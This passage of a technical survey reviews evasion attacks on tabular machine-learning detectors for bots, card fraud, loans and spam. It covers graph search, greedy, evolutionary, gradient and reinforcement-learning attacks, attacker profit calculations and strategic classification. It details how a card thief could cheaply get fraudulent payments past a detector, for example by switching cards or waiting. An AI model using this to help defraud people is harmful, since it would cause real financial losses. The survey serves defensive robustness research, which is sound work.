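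On average, 2.2 changes were enough to flip the decision, and 3.9 made the model at least 75% confident that the account was human. The number varied a lot between accounts, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.7 respectively. The model gave one bot a 12% chance of being human, which rose to 54% after the bot dropped one type of app and moved up one bucket in the number of tweets it had marked as favourites. Another bot, which posted through an automation tool, started at 1% and needed five changes: dropping the tool, adding two other types of app, and moving up one bucket in both replies and account age.

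These counts are a poor measure of effort. Moving up one age bucket could mean waiting up to three months, yet it counts the same as switching apps. The graph also lets the list of apps change independently of the feature that counts them, so some of the resulting accounts may be impossible.

Kulynych and colleagues compared the minimal costs with the usual measure of robustness, the L1 distance to the decision boundary when features can take any value. The minimal cost in the graph was up to 26 times that distance for flipping the decision and up to 486 times for reaching 75% confidence, so the continuous measure can make evasion look far easier than it is. This is partly because an attacker whose account is very close to the boundary still has to make one whole change to cross it.

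A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search when the goal was to flip the decision, and between 2 and 31 times fewer for the 75% goal. It did not always finish sooner, because each estimate takes time to compute. Kulynych and colleagues attribute this partly to their Python code. Weighted A* with ε = 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. For every ε they tried, up to 10, the evasions that just flipped the decision had the minimal cost. For the 75% goal, only a few cost more than the minimum, and none by more than 20%, far less than the formal guarantee allows.

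The performance of A* depends on the size of the heuristic relative to the cost of a single change. With L1 distance, each change cost 2 and the heuristic averaged 2.18. With L∞, each change cost 1 and the heuristic averaged only 0.059. This was too small to separate most versions, so A* searched nearly everything at each cost level, as uniform-cost search does. A random heuristic was fast but returned evasions that cost up to 11 times the minimum.

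**Transfer to other models.** A* needs the detector's weights, which outsiders rarely have. An attacker could instead train a similar model, attack that, and hope the result also evades the real detector. Kulynych and colleagues tested this by running the altered accounts through four other models trained on the same data.

| Other model | Its accuracy | Evasions that just flipped the decision | Evasions with 75% confidence |
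|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 80% | 49% transferred | 84% transferred |
| Small neural network | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Boosted trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 73% | 100% |

The cheapest evasions stop just past the decision boundary of the model they were designed for, so they may fall short of another model's boundary. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that the high-confidence accounts transfer better because they look more like real human accounts. An attacker without access to the detector can therefore compensate by making more changes. However, the test favored the attacker because all the models were trained on the same 1,160 accounts.

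Extra confidence is much harder to get when changes cost money and only some are possible. With the dollar prices described earlier, 70% of the accounts could flip the decision, but only 19% could reach 75% confidence at any price. For those 19%, the minimal cost averaged $57.60.

**Hill climbing.** Kulynych and colleagues also tried hill climbing, which keeps only the best version found at each step. It can't return to an earlier choice and offers no guarantee about the cost of the evasion it finds. On the bot accounts, it did as well as weighted A* with ε = 10. Every evasion that flipped the decision had the minimal cost, and high-confidence evasions cost at most 20% more than the minimum.

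Hill climbing can also work using only the model's scores. In a separate experiment, the attacked model used patterns in encrypted traffic to detect visits to censored websites, and users evaded it by adding dummy packets. Hill climbing successfully disguised all 577 recordings tested, which averaged 1,750 packets. It took 0.8 seconds and added 12 packets per recording on average. The fewest packets needed is unknown because an optimal search was infeasible.

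### Universal Greedy

Kireev and colleagues built their attack on the same shortcut. Their Universal Greedy algorithm needs only the detector's score. From the current version v, it rates each neighbour t by how much the fraud score falls per dollar:

(score(v) − score(t)) / c(v, t)

The search moves to the neighbour with the highest rating and repeats this until the detector approves the record or no affordable version remains. Its beam size, the number of candidates it keeps at each step, is one.

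In the payment example, the e-mail domain lowers the log-odds by 0.8 per dollar, the country by 0.064 and the card by 0.05. The greedy search therefore changes the e-mail domain first, which brings the log-odds to +1.1, and then the country, which brings them to +0.2. The payment is still blocked, so it also changes the card and ends at −0.8 for $34.50. The cheapest evasion leaves the e-mail domain alone and costs $34. (The algorithm uses the score between 0 and 1 rather than log-odds, but the order is the same here.)

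The extra 50 cents hardly matters to the attacker, but relying on a greedy search could mislead a defender. With a budget of $34.20, a greedy search that never undid a change would get stuck after changing the e-mail domain and the country, and would wrongly report that no evasion was affordable. A failed greedy attack therefore does not prove that the detector is safe, although a successful one does prove that it is vulnerable at that price.

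Kireev and colleagues compared their rating rule with three others, all with a beam size of one. "Basic greedy" uses the new version's score instead of the improvement. "Potential search" also uses the remaining budget. The third, like A*, adds the cost so far to an estimate, which is based on the model's score. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet.

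| Rule | Payments, $10 budget | Payments, $30 | Payments, no limit | Bots, $1,000 | Bots, $10,000 | Bots, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 45.3 | 56.6 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Potential search | 45.3 | 55.1 | not applicable | 80.0 | 85.2 | not applicable |
| Basic greedy | 42.4 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 80.4 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| A*-style rule | 42.4 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 86.3 |

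With a fixed budget, Universal Greedy beats the next-best rule by at most one point, and basic greedy does slightly better than it on bots when the budget is $1,000. The comparison also doesn't show that Universal Greedy beats full A*. The A*-style rule keeps only one candidate, and its estimate can be too high, so it lacks both properties that make A* optimal.

The large lead on payments with an unlimited budget is hard to interpret. Kireev and colleagues also tried beam sizes of 10 and 100, and report success rates within a percentage point of each other. That holds for the limited budgets, but with an unlimited budget the wider beams succeeded only 56.0% and 56.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a beam of one. Keeping more candidates should not make an attacker with unlimited money less successful, so the 68.2% figure should be explained before anyone relies on it. Speed is a safer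 argument for a narrow beam, since at a $10 budget a beam of one achieved almost six times as much success per unit of running time as a beam of 100.

Kireev and colleagues compared Universal Greedy with projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, which follows the model's gradient and pulls the input back to the nearest allowed point whenever the total change exceeds the limit. They adapted it to tabular data by using a weighted L1 distance to account for the cost of each change and by rounding categorical features to valid values. The method needs a model with gradients, and they ran the comparison only on TabNet. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost at every budget they tried, even when gradient descent took 1,000 steps. However, gradient descent could be adapted in many other ways, and later gradient attacks are much stronger.

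Kireev and colleagues also ran uniform-cost search on the payments to compare the greedy attack's evasions with the cheapest possible ones. On TabNet, the greedy attack's evasions cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Over all three models, the mean was 1.80 times the minimum, but the median was 1, so at least half of the evasions had the minimum cost. A few cost over 100 times the minimum.

A new device type costs $0.10, a new e-mail domain $0.20 and a new card $20, so no evasion can cost more than $20.30. In the cases where the greedy search spent more than 100 times what was needed, it must therefore have changed the card on a payment that a change of 10 or 20 cents would have got through. This would be rare with a linear model, because the greedy search would pick the card over a cheap change that was enough by itself only if the card lowered the score at least 100 times as much. In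 trees and neural networks, the effect of one feature can depend on another, so a first change that looks good for its price can stop a cheap evasion from working.

For a defender, these outliers matter more than the average. If greedy search finds a $20 evasion for a payment that could evade detection for 20 cents, the detector looks a hundred times more robust than it is. These payments had only three features to change, so uniform-cost search was practical and found the exact minimum cost. The home-loan data have 28 changeable features, so a greedy result may be the only one available.

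### Evolutionary and gradient attacks

Graph search is one of several approaches. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 61 attacks from papers collected up to March 2025. They classed 19 as gradient-based, and 13 of those adapted methods from image research. Other attacks train a neural network to produce evasions directly, mostly with the technique behind early image generators. According to the review, the one study that compared several such networks found that most did worse than the best gradient and search attacks. Only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code, so such rankings are difficult to check.

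*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced MOEVA, an attack that imitates evolution. MOEVA creates a population of altered versions of one record, combines the feature values of pairs to produce new candidates, and changes those candidates at random. It then keeps the best candidates for the next generation, judging them by how close they are to fooling the model, how far they are from the original, and how badly they break the rules that real records obey, such as that a web address can't be shorter than the host name it contains. Like Universal Greedy, MOEVA needs only the model's scores.

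Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combined MOEVA with an improved gradient attack called CAPGD. CAPGD repairs broken rules after each step, for example by recalculating a feature that must equal a formula of the others. It also halves its step size when progress stalls, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first because it takes only seconds, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

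Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks and a graph search on five types of neural network and four datasets. The table shows some of their results as robust accuracy, the percentage of cases the model still classifies correctly under attack. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Data and model | No attack | CAPGD | Graph search | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 49.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
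| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 90.9 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |

CAA was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, in nearly every case. Graph search won clearly only on the loan data with STG, a network that learns which features to ignore, and by just 0.6 points. Graph search was also slow, taking 754 seconds on the loan data with TabNet, compared with 23 for CAA. Across all the tests, graph search found evasions for only five records on which both CAPGD and MOEVA had failed.

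The two comparisons used different conditions, so this result need not contradict Kireev and colleagues, who found graph search better than gradient descent. Simonetto and colleagues limited the attacker by L2 distance rather than monetary cost, which suits gradient methods. They stopped the graph search after 100 iterations and gave it 150 possible values for each numeric feature, so every step involved a great many neighbours. They also counted any record that broke a rule as a failed attack, and their graph search could not handle rules that link several features. A transformation graph can enforce such rules by leaving out versions of a record that break them, so this limitation is specific to the implementation they tested.

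If only a few features can change and each change has a cost, graph search can find the evasion with the lowest total cost. If hundreds of numeric features can each change a little, running the gradient attack CAPGD and then the evolutionary attack MOEVA finds far more evasions per minute. But CAPGD can't attack boosted trees, which have no gradients, and neither attack guarantees the lowest cost.

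A failure by one of these attacks should be interpreted as cautiously as a failure by a greedy search. On the botnet data, CAPGD failed against all five models, so a defender who used only that attack would have concluded that all five were safe. MOEVA reduced the robust accuracy of one model to zero, and did the same to two more when Simonetto and colleagues ran it for 1,000 generations instead of 100. One of those two had still scored 94% after the shorter run. None of these experiments included the tabular foundation models that now lead the accuracy benchmarks, so the rankings may differ for them.

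### Learning from blocked payments

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker can test many versions of a record before using one. A card thief may not be able to do this, because every test is a real payment and the only feedback is whether it goes through. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for this situation that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

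The attack divides the features of a payment into three groups. The attacker controls some, such as the amount, and knows but can't change others, such as details of the card. The rest, such as averages over the cardholder's past payments, are hidden from the attacker. For each payment, a small neural network takes the known features as input and outputs a probability distribution over the ones the attacker controls. The attack draws values from that distribution and submits the payment. It gets a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not, and adjusts the network so that successful choices become more likely. At first the choices are nearly random, so early payments mostly gather information.

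Lunghi and colleagues compared this with a mimicry attack, which fits a statistical distribution to the features of a sample of genuine payments and draws new payments from it. Each detector combined a rule that rejected extreme values with either a random forest (many decision trees that vote) or a neural network. The table shows the percentage of payments approved, averaged over all attempts up to that point.

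| Data and detector | Features the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest | All | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| Simulated, forest | All except customer and terminal histories | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Simulated, neural network | All | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Simulated, neural network | All except customer and terminal histories | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |
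| Real, forest | All | 87 | 90 | 91 | 99 |
| Real, forest | A quarter (half hidden) | 46 | 57 | 64 | 34 |
| Real, neural network | A quarter (half hidden) | 88 | 94 | 96 | 26 |

Mimicry works better when the attacker controls every feature, because a complete copy of a genuine payment looks genuine. It fails when the detector can identify the fraud from hidden features. Learning helps most in this case, at least against neural networks. The forests were much harder to fool. On the simulated data with hidden histories, even 4,000 attempts raised the approval rate only to 28%, two percentage points above mimicry. The two types of detector were about equally accurate on ordinary data, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

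The results on real payments are not fully realistic, because the dataset's publisher replaced nearly all the original features with mathematical mixtures of them to protect customers. Lunghi and colleagues therefore picked at random which columns the attacker could control, although a fraudster cannot set such a mixture directly. The simulated data keep the meaning of each feature, but the payments are artificial.

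Lunghi and colleagues also put no price on a failed attempt, although their detector blocks the card along with the payment. Against the forest on simulated data, when the attacker controlled every feature, 255 of the first 300 payments failed. If each failure used up a $20 card, the price Kireev and colleagues assumed, the attacker would have spent $5,100 to get 45 payments approved.

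## Estimating what an attack is worth

The card thief who lost 255 cards to get 45 payments approved spent about $113 on each success. The thief loses money if the payments average $50 but profits if they average $500. An attacker with a fixed budget would treat both cases alike, because the budget limits spending regardless of what the attack brings in.

### A separate budget for each record

Kireev and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, the gain g(x\*), which is what the attacker receives if the altered record x\* gets past the detector. The utility of a successful attack is the gain minus the manipulation cost:

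u(x\*) = g(x\*) − c(x, x\*)

In the last section's example, the cheapest way to get the $267 payment approved was to change the card and the billing country for $34. If the attacker gains the full amount of the payment, the utility is $233. In their talk, Kireev and colleagues compare this payment with one for $28 that is otherwise identical. If the smaller payment needed the same two changes, the attacker would lose $6. An attacker with a budget of $40 per payment would make both, but one who cares about profit would make only the first.

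A utility-bounded adversary attacks only if the utility reaches a chosen margin τ. The margin is zero for an attacker who is content to break even and higher for one who wants a profit. The attacker's problem is to find any feasible version of the record that evades the detector and satisfies

g(x\*) − c(x, x\*) ≥ τ

If none of the permitted changes affects the gain, then g(x\*) = g(x), and the condition becomes

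c(x, x\*) ≤ g(x) − τ

The attacker again has a cost limit, but it now differs for each record. With a margin of $50, the attacker can spend up to $217 on the $267 payment and nothing on the $28 one. Universal Greedy, the search from the last section, works as before with this limit in place of the fixed budget.

Requiring attacks to break even, instead of giving them a fixed budget, can lower the success rate a great deal or hardly at all. On the card payments, attacks succeeded 56.6% of the time with a $30 budget and 56.2% when they only had to break even. The two rates are close because no evasion there costs more than $20.30, and few payments are too small to cover that. On the Twitter bots, the success rate fell from 80.2% with a $1,000 budget to 21.6% when attacks had to break even, so by this measure most of the evasions that $1,000 can buy would lose money.

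### When the attack might fail

These calculations assume that the attacker knows the outcome in advance. This holds in the model used by Kireev and colleagues, where the attacker can test an altered record on the detector and discard it if it fails. A thief who can test a record only by attempting a real payment has to use expected utility, the average of the returns from success and failure, weighted by their probabilities.

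The thief needs the new card before making the payment, so the $34 is spent whether or not the payment goes through. If p is the probability that the $267 payment goes through, the expected utility is $267p − $34. With an even chance of success it is $99.50, and the thief breaks even when p is 34/267, or about 12.7%. If the thief paid the $34 only after a success, the expected utility would be $233p, and any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

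A fuller version also includes the loss L that the attacker suffers if the detector blocks the payment, and the price q of any queries made beforehand:

expected utility = p·g − c − (1 − p)·L − q

The attacker breaks even when p = (c + L + q)/(g + L). The table shows how the break-even point moves with invented values of $100 for L, the attacker's added loss if a payment is blocked, and $50 for q, the cost of the queries.

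| What the thief pays | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $34 for the changes | 12.7% |
| The changes, plus $100 if blocked | 36.5% |
| Both of these, plus $50 for queries | 50.1% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) treats an attacker's loss from being detected as an opportunity cost, the value of the later attacks they can no longer make. This loss can occur without a fine or a confiscated card. On this view, a fraudster risks much more with an established account than with a new one.

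*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) separates initial costs, which the attacker pays once, from ongoing costs and rewards, which add up with each attack. If preparation costs $5,000 and each payment has an expected utility of $99.50, the attacker needs 51 payments to expect a profit.

Scale also lowers the cost per approved payment of learning by trial and error. In the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues that opened this section, 75% of payments had gone through by the 4,000th attempt. At $20 for each blocked card, the attacker would have lost $20,000, or less than $7 per approved payment, compared with $113 over the first 300 attempts. When account histories were hidden from the attacker, the cost was still above $51 per approved payment after 4,000 attempts. Lunghi and colleagues also point out that a pattern that works may stop working when the bank updates its model, a risk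 for slow learners that these sums leave out.

### Reported profits

Kireev and colleagues measured utility on models not trained to resist attack. With fixed budgets, average utility ranged from about $10 to $125 per card payment, depending on the model, and from $400,000 to $600,000 per home loan. The $125 came from TabNet, which nearly every test payment could evade. Attacks on logistic regression succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often, but that model was only 62% accurate even without an attack. On the loans it did no better than chance, so the researchers left it out.

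Attackers who aimed for a minimum profit averaged up to about $200 per payment against TabNet and boosted trees. On the loans, they averaged between $200,000 and $400,000.

By the paper's definition, these averages cover only successful attacks. If so, they overstate what an attacker can expect from a randomly chosen record. For example, if 40% of payments can evade a detector and each of those brings in $100, the average over all payments is $40, not $100.

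The reported figures don't seem to match the paper's definition. An attacker who refuses any profit below $500,000 must average at least $500,000 over the attacks that succeed. Kireev and colleagues tested margins of up to $800,000 on the loans, yet the averages they report for these attackers never exceed $400,000. The $10 at the bottom of the payment range is odd too. Since an evasion costs at most $20.30, the payments that evaded the model with that figure would have to average about $30 or less, while those that evaded TabNet averaged at least $125. Counting failed attacks as zero profit would explain both results. The figures would then be averages over every record attacked, which is more useful to a defender, but the paper's definition would be wrong.

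### What the attacker really gains

Kireev and colleagues measure the attacker's gain by the payment amount for card fraud, the loan size for loan applications, and the follower count for bots.

The payment amount is a fair upper limit on what an attacker gains from card fraud. But a thief who buys goods for $267 and resells them at half price receives $133.50, which cuts the utility from $233 to $99.50. Someone else still loses the full $267. The amount is therefore a better measure of the damage than of the attacker's incentive. A defender needs to estimate the damage to decide which payments to protect first, and the incentive to judge whether anyone would bother to attack them.

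The size of a loan is a much worse measure of an attack's value. It makes sense for a borrower who plans to disappear with the money, but one who intends to repay gains only the use of the money, or a lower interest rate than other lenders offer. If a borrower defaults on a home loan, the lender may still recover part of it by selling the house.

Suppose an applicant for a $500,000 loan must spend $10,000 to improve an outside credit score. If the whole loan counts as gain, the utility is $490,000, and doubling the cost of the improvement would lower it by only 2%. If getting the loan is worth $25,000 to the applicant, the utility is $15,000, and if it is worth $5,000, the attack loses money. The reported profits of $400,000 to $600,000 therefore mainly reflect the size of the loans and don't show that manipulating applications is lucrative.

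Overestimating the gain from an attack also overestimates the attacker's budget. If the estimated gain is $500,000, an attacker who only wants to break even can spend that much on altering one application. At the assumed price of $1 per extra dollar of income, the attacker could add $400,000 of income and have $100,000 left over. Almost no real applicant would do this, but a defender relying on the estimate would have to guard against it.

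Subtracting an attack's cost in dollars from a bot's follower count implies that each follower is worth $1. At that rate, an attacker could spend up to $500 on evasion for an account with 500 followers without losing money. At 10 cents per follower, the limit would be $50, and fewer than 21.6% of the attacks would break even.

### Free queries and fixed amounts

A graph search queries the model thousands of times to produce one altered record, and Kireev and colleagues don't include these queries in the attacker's costs. That is reasonable if the attacker runs the search on a private copy of the model, but on a live system some of the queries would set off alarms.

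Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, criticise earlier work for counting all queries equally. A query that the system flags as bad is worse for the attacker, because it can lead to usage limits or a suspended account. They redesigned existing attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, although some of the new versions needed many more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) calls this a promising first step but objects that the attacks still make a few hundred bad queries, which is plenty to alert a defender. In the running example, if each flagged query cost the thief a $20 card, 12 of them would wipe out the $233 profit.

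It is also doubtful that the gain stays fixed, since a thief can usually choose how much to spend. Kireev and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker change a payment's amount, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Attacks on undefended models had much the same success rates and utilities as when the amount was fixed.

The result is unsurprising because each dollar added to the payment costs the attacker a dollar. Raising the payment from $267 to $2,000 adds $1,733 to both the gain and the cost, so the utility is still $233. A larger amount can help the attacker only if it happens to lower the fraud score. But a thief spending someone else's money doesn't pay a dollar for each extra dollar. If the increase were free and the payment still went through, the utility would be $1,966. The test therefore leaves out the most obvious reason to change the amount, which is to steal more money.

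Fraudsters may also switch to smaller, more frequent transactions when they learn that a huge one is likely to attract attention, an example given by Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. The value of that plan depends on the whole series of payments, so a calculation for one payment at a time will miss it. The learning attack of Lunghi and colleagues covers a series, but its reward ignores the amounts, so its success rates measure how many payments get through rather than how much money they bring in.

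The bank may still reverse an approved payment if the cardholder disputes it or an investigator finds it the next day. If the bank reverses 40% of approved payments before the thief benefits, the expected gain from a $267 payment falls to about $160, and the utility to about $126.

Kireev and colleagues reply that an attacker can estimate the risk of detection, for example from public statistics, and subtract the expected loss from the gain. This is correct under the expected-utility formula, but their experiments don't do it and use the full amount of each payment. Even with the subtraction, a record has a simple budget only if every version of it carries the same risk. If a new billing country makes a later review more likely, then changing the country lowers the expected gain and also costs $14. A graph search can still handle this by calculating the utility of each version it reaches,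 but g(x) − τ is no longer the right cost limit.

### When the defender doesn't know the attacker's sums

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model also maximises expected utility, but the average is over messages rather than uncertain outcomes, because the spammer knows exactly how the filter works and can tell whether each message will pass. The spammer will disguise a message only if the cost is no more than the value of getting through minus the value of being caught. The experiments set the value of being caught at zero, but the model allows a penalty.

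Such a penalty deters attackers who have the option of giving up, but makes the others spend more on disguise. Suppose again that a blocked payment costs the thief $100. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker sends every record, altered or not. Successful evasion then brings in $267 and avoids a loss of $100, so the attacker will pay up to $367 for it. For an attacker who can choose not to send the record, the same penalty raises the break-even chance of success from 12.7% to 36.5%.

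Naveiro and colleagues drop the assumption that each side knows the other's costs and rewards, and use adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a defender who models how the opponent thinks, derives a probability for each of the opponent's possible actions, and chooses the response with the highest expected utility.

The defender doesn't know the attacker's gain, the loss if caught, the cost of each change, or the attacker's own estimate of the chance of being caught, so they assign each a range of values with probabilities. A computer simulates thousands of attackers by drawing values from these ranges and works out the best move for each. The estimated probability of a change is the share of simulated attackers who choose it.

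Suppose the defender is sure that the $267 payment costs $34 to disguise, but knows only that the attacker's estimate of p lies between 0 and 30%, with every value equally likely. The attacker will go ahead if that estimate is above 12.7%, so the defender puts the probability of attack at 58%, whereas a fixed guess at the estimate would have given only a yes or a no. When a record arrives, the detector considers every original record that a fraudster could have turned into it, and weights each by how common such frauds are and how likely the change is.

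Naveiro and colleagues tested a new spam filter on 4,601 e-mails, each described by which of 54 words it contained. The spammer could add one word at a cost of 0.5 units, gained 5 units if the message got through and lost 5 if it didn't. The new filter classified more than 90% of the messages correctly under attack, while an ordinary filter let much of the altered spam through. The new filter did better under attack than the ordinary filter did on unaltered mail.

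The test favoured the defender, whose ranges were centred on the spammer's true values. In a harder test, the spammer's beliefs about being caught differed from what the defender expected. Accuracy stayed above 87%, and the method held up better than a filter based on a single guess with no allowance for error. If the guess was nearly right, the two did about equally well, and a defender who allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. This test changed only the spammer's beliefs, so it doesn't show what happens if the defender is wrong about the gain or the costs.

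The method also needs a lot of computing. With 54 words and no limit on the spammer's changes, each message has 2⁵⁴ possible originals. If the spammer can add only one word, there are at most 55.

Naveiro and colleagues also assume that the attacker likes risk. They value a net gain of m units at exp(ρm), where ρ is around 0.5. Under this formula, an attacker would accept a gamble that wins or loses 5 units with only a 7.6% chance of winning, whereas one who only counts money would need at least an even chance. If real fraudsters also like risk, a break-even point calculated in dollars is too high, so a defender who relies on it will dismiss some attacks that fraudsters would try.

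### Strategic classification

A separate line of research applies almost the same calculation to people who aren't criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school selected students by this number, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then decides whether to change the record. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and makes the change only if it costs less than 2. This is a utility-bounded adversary with a margin of zero and the same gain for every record. Kireev and colleagues' main addition is to let the gain differ between records, as it does between a $28 payment and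 a $267 one.

Hardt and colleagues note that the two players' interests can overlap, since both benefit when a good student gets into a good college. Early work on spam instead treated one side's gain as the other's loss. The Jury wants to classify people according to their original records, and can do so by anticipating how people will change them.

Suppose a place at a school is worth $200 to parents, a book costs $2, and the school wants children from homes with more than 150 books. Parents will buy up to 99 books, since 100 would cost as much as the place is worth. The school can therefore set the requirement at 250. A family with 151 books will buy 99 more and get in, while a family with 150 won't find it worthwhile. The school admits exactly the children it wants, but many of their families have to buy useless books.

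The 250-book cutoff is perfect only if the school knows the price of books. If books cost $1 each, any family with more than 50 can profitably reach 250. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) studies this problem for a defender who must commit to one classifier without observing how people respond. It gives an example with two possible cost functions, each with a different perfect classifier.

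Most work in this field assumes that the cost of manipulation is known. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes the typical setup as a single cost function that applies to everyone and is known to the defender. Hardt and colleagues offer some evidence that a rough estimate can be enough. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using approximate costs and both more and less manipulation than their theory predicted. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little manipulation.

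Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable", meaning that each version of a record has a price and the contestant pays the difference to move to a more expensive one. Books fit this pattern because going from 50 to 100 costs money and going back is free. The card prices of Kireev and colleagues don't fit, because switching from one type of card to another costs $20 in either direction. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

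Predicting the attacker's response can also be difficult. If the classifier is linear and the cost of a change is its straight-line distance, a formula gives the attacker's best change. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) explains that for other models, the defender needs a procedure to compute the best change. Graph search is one such procedure for tabular data where each change has a listed cost.

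Strategic classification also covers the choice between manipulating one's features and really improving. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), neither is certain to work. People near the threshold are the most tempted to manipulate, because a small push will probably be enough. When improvement costs little, people further away choose to improve. When it costs a lot, everyone who acts at all manipulates. Paying off debts and forging a payslip may change a loan applicant's data in the same way at the same cost, so a utility calculation that uses only the table would treat them as the same attack.

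## From feature vectors to the records behind them

When a thief switches to another stolen card, that one action can change dozens of columns in a detector's table. Banks calculate many of those columns from a card's past payments, so the thief can't edit them one at a time. Most of the attacks described so far treat columns as separately editable, so testing a detector against them can make it look weaker or stronger than it is.

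### One action, many features

Suppose a thief paid $20 with a card 23 hours ago, $30 three hours ago, $50 two hours ago and $100 an hour ago, and now wants to pay $200. The table shows six features that a bank might calculate, counting the new payment in each total. It also shows how they would change if the thief halved the new payment, waited two hours or used a card with no history.

| Feature | Original | Pay $100 | Wait two hours | New card |
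|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $200 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Payments in 24 hours | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total in 24 hours | $400 | $300 | $380 | $200 |
| Average in 24 hours | $80 | $60 | $95 | $200 |
| Amount divided by average | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 1 |
| Time since last payment | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours | None |

Waiting and switching cards each change five features but not the amount. Waiting also raises the average, because the $20 payment drops out of the 24-hour window.

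Working detectors have many more features like these. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) used about 250 features that experts had designed for a production system. Some build on other features. For example, one scores how unusual an amount is compared with the card's spending over the past week.

One action can change even more in a record graph. In YelpChi, the set of 45,954 Yelp reviews discussed earlier, the average fraudulent review has about 143 links to reviews of the same product with the same star rating. If its author changes the rating from five stars to four, the review loses those links and gains a link to every other four-star review of the product. Moving the review to another account replaces its same-user links with links to every review that account has posted.

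### What a real change has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues describe the step from records to columns as a function φ that turns a real object z into a vector x = φ(z). An attacker applies a series of real changes T to the object, and the model scores φ(T(z)). The paper identifies four kinds of constraint on T, and although its examples come mostly from software, all four have counterparts in payments.

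An attacker can make only some changes to the records. A thief can make another payment but can't erase an old one. The altered record must also still serve the attacker's purpose, so a payment that no longer brings the thief any money is useless. It must look plausible to a person who checks it, and the change must survive any automatic cleaning before the model scores the record. A misspelled address won't help if the bank corrects the spelling first.

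Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the final vector as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the intended change and η contains the side effects. In the card example, suppose the thief wants to lower the number of recent payments from five to one. A new card does this, but it also raises the average payment from $80 to $200. If the detector treats a high average as suspicious, the side effect could cancel the benefit. Side effects don't follow the direction in which the fraud score falls, so they can help or hurt.

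Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack is possible only if some vector permitted by the feature-space rules evades the model. The converse also holds if the attacker can produce every permitted vector. This is nearly true for images, where an attacker can change any pixel independently, but not for payments.

A defender who finds no evading vector can therefore rule out real attacks only if the search covered every permitted vector and the rules permit every vector that real actions can produce.

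### Two opposite errors

Suppose a test lowers the number of payments in the example from five to one but leaves the total at $400 and the average at $80. No card history could produce that vector, since the average of a single $400 payment is $400. If the vector evades the detector and the test counts it as a success, the detector looks weaker than it is. Impossible values also help explain why continuous distances understated the cost of disguising Twitter bots, by up to 26 times for changing the detector's decision and up to 486 times for changing it with high confidence.

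A test makes the opposite error when it charges for each changed feature, as with the loan applicant's address. At $20 per feature, the new card would cost $100 instead of $20 because it changes five features. A test with a $30 budget would therefore miss this attack, and the detector would look safer than it is. Treating the payment count as fixed also makes the detector look too safe, because the thief can't edit the count in the bank's database but can reset it by using another card.

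Both errors disappear if each edge in the transformation graph is a real action the thief can take, with one price, and each node is a possible version of the payment and its history. The analyst calculates the features at each node, then runs the detector on them to get a score. This takes a lot of computation, because a search may visit thousands of nodes and each may require new totals over millions of payments.

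### Recalculating features during an attack

Melo and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, developed a faster way to do this, which they call attack propagation. Their attacker changes only raw fields, such as the amount, time, location or card, and the method then works out how the calculated features change.

Some updates are exact. For example, if a card's total for the past hour is 1,200 and the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Switching to a new card resets that card's counts to their starting values. The method copies the card's details as a set from another card in the data to keep them consistent with one another.

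Changing the time of a payment is harder because different payments then fall inside each window. The method uses two approximations:

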